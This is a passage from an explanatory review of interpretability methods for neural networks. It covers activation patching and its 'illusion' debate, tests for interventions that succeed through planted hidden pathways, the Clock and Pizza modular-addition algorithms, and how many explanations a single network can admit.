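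A third approach is to learn what natural activations look like, without any hypothesis about the algorithm. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from examples, on a billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model. To correct an edited activation, they mix it half and half with random noise and run the diffusion model for 20 steps to remove the noise. This is meant to make the activation look natural while keeping the meaning of the edit.

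The team tested this on steering, where researchers add a vector to push a model's text towards a topic or tone. Strong steering often produces garbled text. In one example, the steered model repeated "the determination of the method" over and over, but with corrected activations it wrote a nearly normal sentence. Across several tests, the correction made the text more fluent at the same steering strength.

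The longest training run took 5.6 days on one GPU. The generator for the Llama model with 8 billion weights has 3.4 billion of its own, but the Fréchet distance, a standard measure of difference, was 5.93 between its samples and real activations, compared with 2.60 between two sets of real activations. In a series of smaller experiments, halving the remaining gap between the training loss and its estimated minimum took about 60 times as much computing. The correction also loses information, since passing unedited activations through it slightly worsened the model's predictions. It treats each token position separately in a single layer, so it can't detect unnatural combinations across positions or layers.

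Correcting an activation to make it look natural can also make mechanisms harder to study. If one feature normally appears with another, the correction may add the second feature, and the experimenter then can't tell which of the two changed the output.

This difficulty affects any test confined to natural states, because such a test can't separate variables that always vary together. Redwood Research lists this among the limits of causal scrubbing: if two features are perfectly correlated in the data, a component that detects one will pass as a detector of the other. An example from Grant and colleagues shows what is at stake. Suppose the output is

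$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

and $h_1$ always equals $h_2$ on ordinary inputs. The two then cancel, and only $h_3$ and $h_4$ determine the answer. One input gives the state (1, 1, 1, 1), with $y = 1$, and another gives (3, 3, −1, −1), with $y = -1$. Copying only $h_2$ from the second state into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and $y = -1$, exactly the second input's output.

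This result correctly shows that the output depends on $h_2$ with a weight of −1, but it is misleading if taken to show that $h_2$ determines the answer in normal operation. No experiment restricted to natural states could have found this dependence, because in those states $h_1$ always changes by the same amount as $h_2$. Grant and colleagues doubt that exact cancellation is common in practical models. Strong correlation is much more common, and it makes natural examples that separate two variables rare, if any exist.

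### Perturbing brains within their usual patterns

Neuroscientists face the same choice with much cruder tools. Neurons in a population are correlated, so a few shared patterns can describe most of their joint activity. Shenoy and Kao (2021), in *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics*, call the space of these patterns a manifold. A within-manifold perturbation moves the population to a state it could have reached naturally, and an outside-manifold perturbation moves it to a state it would not have reached naturally.

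Shenoy and Kao argue that electrical or optogenetic stimulation is generally outside the manifold unless the experimenter has designed it around the population's natural patterns. A within-manifold perturbation usually requires exciting some neurons and inhibiting others, individually and with millisecond precision. They expect within-manifold experiments to show how a population's state affects behaviour, but they also consider outside-manifold perturbations useful because these can reveal dynamics that recordings of natural activity would miss.

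Full access makes it easy to exert the control that Shenoy and Kao ask for, but researchers in both fields still struggle to identify which patterns are natural, because they have to estimate them from a sample of inputs. Shenoy and Kao also mention perturbing neural activity without touching the neurons, by changing the task. For example, an experimenter can move a visual target while the animal is preparing to reach for it. The equivalent in a language model is to edit the text. The network then reaches the resulting state by itself, but many components change at once, and the experimenter still has to work out which of them mattered.

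## Can an intervention give the expected answer by the wrong route?

In Grant and colleagues' small network, a patch gave the right answer by switching on $u_3$, a unit that doesn't affect the network's ordinary decisions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) had already described a general way this can happen when an experimenter patches one direction in activation space instead of a whole component.

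A patch along a direction changes the output as expected only if two conditions hold. The two inputs must differ along the direction, since otherwise the patch changes nothing, and later layers must respond to changes along it. A direction can meet both conditions without being where the network keeps the feature, because it can be a mixture of two unrelated directions that each meet only one.

### Mixing two directions

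Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 if the input has some feature and −1 if it doesn't, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every ordinary input, but changing it would change the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant. For simplicity, let the output equal the second coordinate.

The base activation is (−1, 0) and the source activation is (1, 0). Patching along the unit vector $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives the base the source's position along $v$ and leaves the rest of it alone:

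$$\hat{h} = h_{\text{base}} + \big(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}}\big)\,v = (-1,\ 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,\ 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0,\ 1)$$

| What the patch copies | Edited activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Position along $v$ | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only the last patch changes the output, even though the source's second coordinate was 0. The two inputs differ by 2 in the first coordinate, and the patch turns half of that difference into a change in the second. When $v$ is at an angle $\alpha$ to the first axis, the second coordinate changes by $2\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$, which is largest at 45 degrees. A search for the largest effect will therefore tend to mix the two directions equally.

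In a slightly larger example, the patch also gives exactly the answer that the experimenter expects. A network turns its input $x$ into three hidden units $(x, 0, x)$ and computes

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

so it simply copies its input through $h_3$. Take a base input of 1 and a source input of 5. Copying $h_3$ from the source gives the hidden state (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the equal mixture of $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again $4 + 1 = 5$. The outputs alone can't show which of the two patches used the network's normal route.

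### A layer with little to do

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the name-moving task. Wang and colleagues had found that the outputs of a few attention heads in layers 7 and 8 encode whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence, and that the name mover heads in layers 9 and 10 use this information to pick the other name. The layer 8 MLP lies between the two groups, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it.

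This MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix converts their activations into the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. The matrix must therefore map at least three quarters of the activation dimensions to zero, so many directions are disconnected from the layer's output.

The team used alignment search to find one direction in these neurons that, when patched, would make the model behave as if the two names had appeared in the other order. They ran a second search on the residual stream just after layer 8. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. At 100%, the model has no preference left on average, and above 100% it tends to prefer the wrong name.

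| What the patch copies | Neurons of the MLP layer | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. (Every direction there is connected to at least one later component, so the team removed the part of the learned direction that the name movers don't read.) In the MLP layer, patching the learned direction removed nearly half of the preference, while copying the whole layer slightly strengthened it. The disconnected part of the direction has no effect when patched by itself, but removing it eliminated most of the direction's effect.

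The directions also worked on new names, places, objects and sentence templates, so the search hadn't just memorised its training sentences. When the team repeated the search with random weights in place of the MLP layer's own, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. The effect therefore seems to depend mainly on where the layer is in the network, rather than on what it learned.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLP layers between a component that writes a feature to the residual stream and one that reads it. The layer's neurons receive the feature along with everything else in the stream, so some disconnected direction will probably vary with the feature. The layer's output matrix can also write in the direction that the later component reads, so some combination of neurons will produce the same signal.

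They found the same pattern for facts. In GPT-2 XL, a patch along one learned direction could make the model output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part, and copying the whole MLP layer had almost no effect. They also showed that such patches correspond closely to a common way of editing facts, which makes a small change to one layer's output matrix. This would explain an earlier finding that such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

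### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend alignment search, which several of them had helped to develop. They agree that the geometry is common in MLP layers but object to the word "illusion" and consider the evidence from real models weak.

One objection is that the effect was small. The patch in the MLP layer removed 46.7% of the preference but changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues got about the same accuracy when they repeated the search, and they interpret 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that the percentage of the preference removed can be misleading. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of one of two names from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference without visibly changing the model's behaviour.

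Makelov and colleagues had argued that one component rarely changes an answer alone, since four heads write the position signal and three others do most of the reading. That is a good reason to take a 46.7% effect seriously. Still, the direction in the example only contributes to the expected change, and an experimenter who required high interchange accuracy would have rejected it.

The fact experiment has a more serious weakness, because Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only make the model return the source's answer and probably wouldn't work for other facts. This criticism doesn't apply to the name experiment, which used separate test sentences.

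Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for disconnected parts can reject a good direction. In the three-unit network, the output depends only on the hidden state's component along (0, 2, 1), and the $h_3$ direction's component along that vector is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shortened vector raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the original effect, even though $h_3$ is the unit that carries the input.

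This figure depends on the vector's length. Wu and colleagues say that stretching the vector back to length 1 would increase the loss, but in this network it restores the full effect, and the output is 5 again. Stretching also restores the full effect of the misleading mixture of $h_1$ and $h_2$, because anything left after the removal must point along (0, 2, 1). Without stretching, the mixture keeps 40% of its effect, which is more than $h_3$ keeps. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't identify the good direction here. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the layer has 768 outputs instead of one. The comparison with copying the whole layer doesn't depend on this test.

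### Is control enough?

Better experiments could settle how large the effect is and whether the directions generalise. In the dispute over the word "illusion", though, both sides can accept every measurement and still describe the network differently.

Wu and colleagues show this by rotating the hidden units of the three-unit network. In place of $h_1$ and $h_2$, they use their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$. In these coordinates the network computes

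$$y = x - x + x$$

where the first term comes from the misleading direction, the second from the direction perpendicular to it, and the third from $h_3$. Under this description, the misleading direction does carry the input and does affect the output. On ordinary inputs another direction exactly cancels its effect, and the patch removes the cancellation by changing only one of the two.

Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is possible but think it is less likely to be correct for GPT-2. They argue that strong signals should rarely cancel almost exactly, and that a direction that also appears with random weights is weak evidence of what the layer learned. They also assume that MLP layers and attention heads are meaningful units. They concede that the direction would be much harder to call illusory if an analyst could freely mix activations from different components.

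The two sides also want different things from an explanation. Wu and colleagues judge a proposed algorithm by how well researchers can use it to control the network through matching interventions, and more than one algorithm may qualify. Makelov and colleagues want to know which parts the network relies on when nobody intervenes. The idea that an intervention can give the right answer by the wrong route makes sense only under the second aim.

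*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a successful patch identifies only a sufficient "control handle". Other parts of the model may work equally well, and the output might have been the same without the patched part. A control handle is enough for steering a model, but the claim that GPT-2's MLP layer keeps track of name positions is about how the model normally works, and the −8% from copying the whole layer is evidence against that claim.

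### When a part has more effect than the whole

Copying the whole state at a site requires no training, so it is a useful baseline for learned directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, used it to measure how often a learned direction has a larger effect than the whole state that contains it.

They prove that patching effects are additive, at least approximately when the change is small. If we split a state into perpendicular parts and patch each one separately, the changes in the output add up to the change from patching the entire state. In the two-coordinate example, patching along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the output by +1, patching along the perpendicular direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ changes it by −1, and patching both coordinates changes it by 0. A part can therefore have more effect than the whole only if patching the rest of the state moves the output in the opposite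 direction, so a larger effect doesn't necessarily mean that the part represents the feature more cleanly.

Tanyel and Ayvaz ran alignment search at thousands of sites in six models with up to a billion weights. Each site was the residual stream at one position in a sentence, after one layer. At 16,489 of 18,221 sites, intervening on the learned direction changed the output significantly more than copying the whole state did. At 4,300 sites, intervening on the direction had an effect even though copying the whole state, alone or together with another part of the sentence, had no detectable effect. We would expect this if the search had found directions of the kind Makelov and colleagues constructed.

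Most of the effects at those 4,300 sites were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of switching the whole input and nine in ten below 43%. But some sites could badly mislead an experimenter. When a small Qwen model read a movie review, copying the whole state from one of the middle layers at the verb had 9% of the effect of switching the review, while copying only the learned direction had 86%.

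Much of the excess comes from the training objective. Alignment search usually trains a direction to make the source's answer as probable as possible, so a larger effect always improves the score. At the last state before the output, directions trained this way typically had 1.6 to 3 times the effect of switching the whole input, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz started from the same initial directions but trained them to match the effect of switching the whole input, the result was typically within about 3% of that effect. Changing the objective also removed most of the excess inside the network.

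These results complicate Makelov and colleagues' advice to search in the residual stream, where they thought misleading directions were less likely. Even in their own experiment, the learned direction in the stream removed 140.7% of the preference, compared with 123.6% for the whole stream. The direction passed their other checks and may still be correct, but its larger effect isn't evidence that it isolates the position signal better.

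### Planting hidden pathways

In a real model, nobody knows in advance which successful interventions used the wrong route, so Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways of their own. They used GPT-2 small (124 million weights), two Pythia models (1.4 and 6.9 billion) and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran about 1.4 million interventions across 928 configurations, each combining a model, a task, a site and either a kind of pathway or none. In one task, the model chooses a singular or plural verb, as in "The keys near the cabinet are". In the other, it chooses "he" or "she" after a sentence about, say, a king.

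A planted unit reads a direction $u$ in the input $x$ to a later MLP layer and computes

$$a = \max(0,\ u \cdot x - b)$$

Liu and Chen set the threshold $b$ slightly above the largest value of $u \cdot x$ on any of their test prompts. The unit therefore stays at 0 on all of them, and the model's answers don't change. If an intervention pushes $u \cdot x$ past the threshold, the unit turns on and can change the answer. They planted 24 such units at a time and used four kinds of pathway:

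- The units affect the answer directly, as new neurons.
- They drive one existing neuron far outside its usual range.
- They spread the drive over 64 existing neurons.
- They spread it over 128 existing neurons, each of which stays within its usual range, so that only the combination is unnatural.

Liu and Chen know where the pathways are, so they can repeat any successful intervention with the pathways switched off. If the answer then returns to what it was before the intervention, the intervention had succeeded by the wrong route.

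### Can distance or clamping reveal the wrong route?

Liu and Chen then tested whether various scores could identify the wrong-route successes without using information about the pathways. They judged each score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-route success scores higher than a randomly chosen right-route success. For example, if two wrong-route successes score 5 and 2, and two right-route successes score 3 and 1, the wrong-route success scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the score tends to be higher for right-route successes.

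An obvious way to detect wrong-route successes is to measure how far the edited activation lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen measured its distance to the nearest natural activation and its distance from the local pattern formed by the 30 nearest. Neither measure had an AUROC above 0.62 for any model, task or kind of pathway. On the pronoun task, both were always below 0.5, so wrong-route successes tended to be closer to natural states than normal-route ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit may be enough to trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer by the normal route often takes a larger one. A distance that accounts for correlations between coordinates did better in some cases, reaching 0.82, but fell to 0.28 in others.

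Their own test looks at what happens after the edit. For each answer, they first record the range of every later MLP neuron over ordinary runs that give this answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the intervention while clamping the neurons, which means moving any value outside its range to the nearest limit. If $m$ is the margin by which the edited model prefers its answer, $m_{\text{clamped}}$ is the margin for the same answer after clamping, and $m_{\text{typical}}$ is the median margin on ordinary prompts, the score is

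$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max(0,\ m - m_{\text{clamped}})}{m_{\text{typical}}}$$

Suppose the edited model prefers "she" by 4 logits, clamping activations to their usual ranges reduces that preference to 1, and the typical margin is 3. The hidden-pathway contribution (HPC) score is then $(4 - 1)/3 = 1$, so activity outside the usual ranges contributed as much to the preference as an ordinary prompt would. An edit that has no effect on later layers scores 0, however far it moved the activation.

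Clamping can't detect unnatural combinations of ordinary values, so Liu and Chen added a step that first moves each layer's activations towards patterns seen in similar natural runs. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models and both tasks.

| Score | Some neurons leave their usual range | Only the combination is unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
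| Clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Clamping with the extra step | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The figures in the middle column are high partly because clamping a newly planted neuron to its usual range means setting it to 0, which is almost how Liu and Chen decided which successes were wrong. They therefore treat these pathways as a sanity check. The last column is the harder test. The extra step raised the AUROC there to between 0.73 and 0.85 for both Pythia models and for Qwen's verb task, but the AUROC was still no better than chance on Qwen's pronoun task.

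### Searches that find the shortcut

Alignment search regularly used the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen trained it on models with pathways of the first three kinds. Depending on the model and the pathway, 81% to 100% of its successful interventions got more than half of their margin from the planted units. Gradient descent optimizes only for the expected answer, so it will use whichever route produces that answer most easily.

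On the verb task, the search relied on these pathways in at most 7% of its successes in GPT-2, but in 47% to 76% in Qwen. Liu and Chen attribute the low share in GPT-2 to competition from a strong natural signal for singular and plural. The search also used pathways of the fourth kind less often, in 6% to 25% of its successes on the pronoun task.

Liu and Chen also ran a search that excluded the 32 directions along which natural activations vary most, as well as the direction that ordinary alignment search had found in the unmodified model. If the excluded directions contain the real signal, any success must come from elsewhere. With the first three kinds of pathway, this restricted search still succeeded on 8% to 26% of the pronoun examples, and at least three quarters of those successes depended mainly on the planted units.

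In GPT-2, Liu and Chen largely fixed the unrestricted search by adding a penalty for pushing later MLP activations away from their natural patterns. On the pronoun task, with the first three kinds of pathway, the share of successes that depended on planted units fell from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't fix the restricted search, where at least 92% of the remaining successes still used the planted route.

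### What happens in unmodified models?

The planted pathways show that a search will exploit a shortcut if one exists, but not how often trained models contain one. To look for shortcuts that had not been planted, Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to the unmodified models and counted a success as suspect if its score was above 1. With whole-state patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary alignment search, the highest share of suspect successes was 0.8%, for GPT-2 on the pronoun task. Qwen had none.

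The restricted search gave less uniform results. In the larger Pythia model, a search that excluded only the direction of greatest natural variation and the direction found by ordinary search succeeded on about a quarter to a third of examples. None of those 2,232 successes was suspect, so the search had probably found more of the genuine signal outside the excluded directions. In Qwen, the same restricted search succeeded on only 6% of verb examples, and 49 of its 154 successes (32%) were suspect. When the search excluded four directions of greatest variation instead of one, 47 of 155 successes were suspect.

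All the suspect cases in Qwen came from edits at the last token. They involved neurons that are active in ordinary runs, but the edits had pushed them outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because, without a planted pathway to switch off, they can't confirm that the model used an abnormal route. Clamping may also cause later layers to compensate, as in self-repair, which can make a decision seem to depend more on the clamped activity than it did.

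The low rates for standard methods are evidence against only some kinds of hidden pathway. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to models with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of wrong-route successes when individual neurons left their usual ranges, but at most 2.6% when only their combination was unnatural. A model could therefore contain many pathways of the second kind and still pass.

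The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the last position in the text, so it can miss a route that runs through attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that a learned direction can make a later attention head attend more strongly to the edited position, even when copying the whole state there would not. When they held all later attention at its original values, 58% of the learned directions' excess effect disappeared. Their 4,300 sites are compatible with Liu and Chen's 0.8% because most of the effects at those sites were too small to change an answer by themselves, and some of the larger ones may have come through attention, which the clamping test does not check.

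## Can several different mechanisms pass the same causal tests?

Even when an intervention acts through the pathways a network normally uses, its result may fit more than one mechanism. Biologists call it degeneracy when different structures or parameter settings produce the same behaviour, and researchers who study artificial networks have borrowed the term for two problems. Two networks may behave alike but work differently, and a single network may fit several explanations even when every weight and activation is accessible.

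If a claim is only about the network being studied, full access solves the problem of differences between networks, because the experimenter can examine that network directly instead of guessing from others. A claim about other networks, including a copy retrained from a new random initialization, still needs its own evidence. Full access helps much less when several explanations fit the same network, because more data about the network may fit all of them equally well.

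### Similar behaviour from different networks

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated millions of versions of a small circuit that produces a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. They varied the strengths of the connections and the electrical properties of the neurons, and very different settings gave nearly the same rhythm. The settings therefore can't be worked out from the rhythm alone. Averaging the settings of several animals may not give a working model either, since the average can describe a circuit that none of the animals has.

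Training can also produce different solutions in recurrent neural networks, whose units feed their activity back to one another over time. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks trained with identical hyperparameters (choices such as size and learning rate) found qualitatively different solutions. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained on the same task with the same loss function developed different internal structures. One recurring feature was that the units producing the slow theta rhythm stayed relatively independent of the others in most training runs. Finding this pattern required comparing many runs.

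Researchers can also search for alternative solutions deliberately. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that trains networks one after another, penalizing each new network when a linear formula can predict its activity from that of earlier ones. The usual solutions to these tasks hold information in stable patterns of activity. The alternatives held it in changing patterns, and some of them did better in difficult conditions that training had not covered. So networks that match on the training task may still behave differently in other conditions.

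### Two ways to add on a clock face

The best-known case in interpretability comes from *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which trained small transformers on modular addition. We add hours this way, so 10 o'clock plus 3 hours is 1 o'clock, but the networks used 59 numbers instead of 12. Many of the networks placed the numbers around a circle, turning each number $a$ into the point $(\cos wa,\ \sin wa)$, where $w$ sets the angle between one number and the next.

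The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. It does this by multiplying coordinates:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$

A matching formula gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer $c$ by

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c)$$

which is largest when $c$ is the right answer.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points instead. By the rules of trigonometry, the midpoint is

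$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The part in large brackets depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network only has to find out which line it is on. That takes absolute values rather than multiplication, and absolute values are easy to build from units that set negative numbers to zero. The resulting score is approximately

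$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos w(a+b-c)$$

On an ordinary clock face, with angles measured from 12, four of the pairs that add up to 1 o'clock give:

| Pair | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 1 | 15° | 0.97 |
| 11 and 2 | 15° | 0.71 |
| 10 and 3 | 15° | 0.26 |
| 5 and 8 | 195° | 0.71 |

The last midpoint is on the other side of the centre but on the same line. The Clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 for every pair, while the Pizza algorithm gives it a score equal to the distance in the table, which is lower when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. The Pizza algorithm fails completely for opposite numbers because their midpoint is always the centre, as with 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, even though the sums differ. Trained networks avoid this failure by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and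 colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%.

The team used this difference in confidence to test which algorithm a network had learned. In a transformer whose attention they held constant, the right answer's logit depended strongly on the distance between the two numbers. When they isolated one circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula for about 75%. In a standard transformer, the right answer's logit depended little on the distance, as expected under the Clock algorithm. Both networks solved the task perfectly. When the team varied the strength of attention between these extremes, networks switched from Pizza to Clock fairly abruptly. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained arranged the numbers in clean circles, so many of the others may use another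 algorithm.

### Are they really two algorithms?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that both kinds of network run the same algorithm. They looked at the first MLP layer and grouped its neurons by frequency, that is, by which circle each one uses. The input to a typical neuron is close to

$$\cos(wa + \phi_L) + \cos(wb + \phi_R)$$

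where $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are shifts the neuron has learned. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron of a group, then the group's inputs depend only on the sum of the two points on the circle, which is the Pizza representation. If the shifts are independent, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded one Clock network and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance within a group of neurons, and the points formed the Pizza disc. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, neurons in both kinds responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, as expected if the shifts are equal. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm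 for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a more abstract account that covers both algorithms. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the network combines the groups to leave a single number.

But the two teams measured different things. Zhong and colleagues examined the logits and how they respond to small changes in the input, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues mostly examined what enters the first MLP layer. Two networks could share that first step and finish the calculation differently. Whether they run "the same algorithm" depends on how much detail an algorithm is supposed to include. Both teams had complete copies of the same two networks, but this did not settle whether the networks run the same algorithm.

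### Thousands of explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations a single network can have. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data allow only one setting of its parameters. By analogy, a network's explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate passes the tests researchers have agreed on.

The team trained tiny networks on XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for a program to try every circuit. They followed the two strategies that interpretability researchers commonly use.

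The circuit-first strategy deletes everything outside a candidate circuit and checks whether the rest still computes XOR. In this network, 85 circuits did so without error. The program then searched for ways to assign every unit in a circuit a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fits the unit's activation on every input. It found 45,543 such assignments, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

In the algorithm-first strategy, researchers start from a formula and look for units that behave like its variables under interchange interventions. This produced a total of 159 perfect mappings for two candidate formulas, with some for each.

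These tests differ a lot in strength. A circuit that still computes XOR after everything else has been deleted is sufficient for the task, but the intact network may not depend on it. The gate readings only have to fit the network's ordinary activations, so testing them involves no intervention.

### Reading the same units in different ways

A network with two hidden units shows where the extra readings come from. Let $A$ and $B$ be 0 or 1, and let

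$$p = \max(0,\ 1.5 - A - B), \qquad q = \max(0,\ 2 - A - B), \qquad y = 3q - 4p$$

The network answers "true" if $y$ is above 0.5.

| Inputs | $p$ | $q$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |
| One of them 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each unit takes three values, but a logic gate outputs only two, so we have to choose a threshold. Suppose $p$ counts as on above 1 and $q$ above 0.5. Then $p$ means "neither input is 1" and $q$ means "not both", and the answer is true when $q$ is on and $p$ is off. But we could also set the thresholds to 0.25 for $p$ and 1.5 for $q$. Now $p$ means "not both" and $q$ means "neither", and the answer is true when $p$ is on and $q$ is off. Both readings fit all the inputs. Méloux and colleagues list a real case in which one unit is "not both" with a threshold of −0.003 and "neither" with a threshold of 0.321.

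An interchange intervention can distinguish these two readings. If we run the network on the base input (0, 0) but copy in $p$ from the input (1, 1), then $p = 0$ and $q = 2$, so $y = 6$ and the network outputs "true". The first reading predicts this, because on that reading the swap turns off "neither" but leaves "not both" on. The second reading predicts "false", because there the swap turns off "not both". The first reading also correctly predicts the result of every other single-unit swap, so the interchange test rejects only the second.

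But the surviving reading can still be written as two formulas for XOR:

$$(A \lor B) \land \lnot(A \land B) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lnot\big((A \land B) \lor \lnot(A \lor B)\big)$$

The symbols $\land$, $\lor$ and $\lnot$ stand for "and", "or" and "not". In the left formula, the variable "at least one" is true when $p$ is low, and "not both" is true when $q$ is high. In the right formula, the variable "both" is true when $q$ is low, and "neither" is true when $p$ is high. Each variable in one formula is the negation of a variable in the other. Both formulas therefore predict the same result for every swap, and no intervention on $p$ and $q$ can distinguish them.

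Méloux and colleagues count these as two algorithms. They tested 56 formulas for XOR in one trained network and found twelve perfect mappings, spread across four of the formulas. Those four include the two above, which occupy the same pairs of units, and two others that repeat an unnecessary step. In all twelve mappings, the same first-layer unit detects whether both inputs are 1, and one or both of the remaining first-layer units detect whether at least one is. Much of the difference between the mappings is in how they label the units and which of two similar units they use. The circuit-first strategy gave 114,230 readings of the same network.

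### Larger networks

As the width of the hidden layers rose from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy, excluding networks where the search found none. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and under 2% had exactly one perfect mapping. The circuit-first figures are underestimates because the program skipped circuits that kept most of the network.

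Training a network on several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations per network fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, and didn't change significantly after that. Méloux and colleagues had expected a fall because a network that performs more tasks has to use its units more efficiently. A language model has far more components than these networks and performs far more tasks, so it isn't clear which effect is larger.

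Nobody can enumerate every explanation of a language model, but Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of a small group of neurons. The three models had roughly 1 to 1.7 billion weights and answered two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose intermediate answer is Simba and final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and copied their activations from a run on the first step alone into the run on the full question. The model then usually preferred "Simba" to "Scar". Copying all 12 activations had this effect in 28 cases, and in 17 of them, two subsets with no neuron in common each produced the effect on its own.

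The models may still contain one mechanism rather than two. The effects of the neurons mostly added up, so each neuron may carry part of a single signal, and any subset that carries enough of it will change the answer. But the result does rule out the claim that these 12 neurons, or any particular few of them, are *the* cause.

In larger networks, researchers also have to choose how to search for circuits. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small's name-moving task with 15,840 combinations of published settings. Of these, 7,561 produced a usable circuit, and a fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers perform the task and how widely the computation is spread. The early layers came out as most important in 48% of cases and the late layers in 44%. Two statements picked at random differed 73% of the time.

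Using the same measure to evaluate circuits, which was the most influential setting, reduced this to 59%. Many of the circuits also differed greatly in size. When Mahale compared only the layers of equal-sized circuits, the figure was 27%, against 38% for random circuits. The circuits therefore contain information about the model, but two careful analysts could still publish contradictory accounts of it.

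### Any algorithm in any network

The algorithm-first strategy relies on causal abstraction, which sets the strictest standard in the field. In its basic form, the standard requires each variable of the algorithm to have its own group of units, though some units may belong to no group. The activations in a group must determine the variable's value, and changing them must have the same effect as changing the variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that the groups matter because agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where in the network each variable is.

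Alignment search relaxes the requirement by transforming the activations first and then assigning the new coordinates to variables. The transformation is normally a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't say that it has to be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible transformation is allowed, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

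- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. Texts satisfy this.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The order of the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

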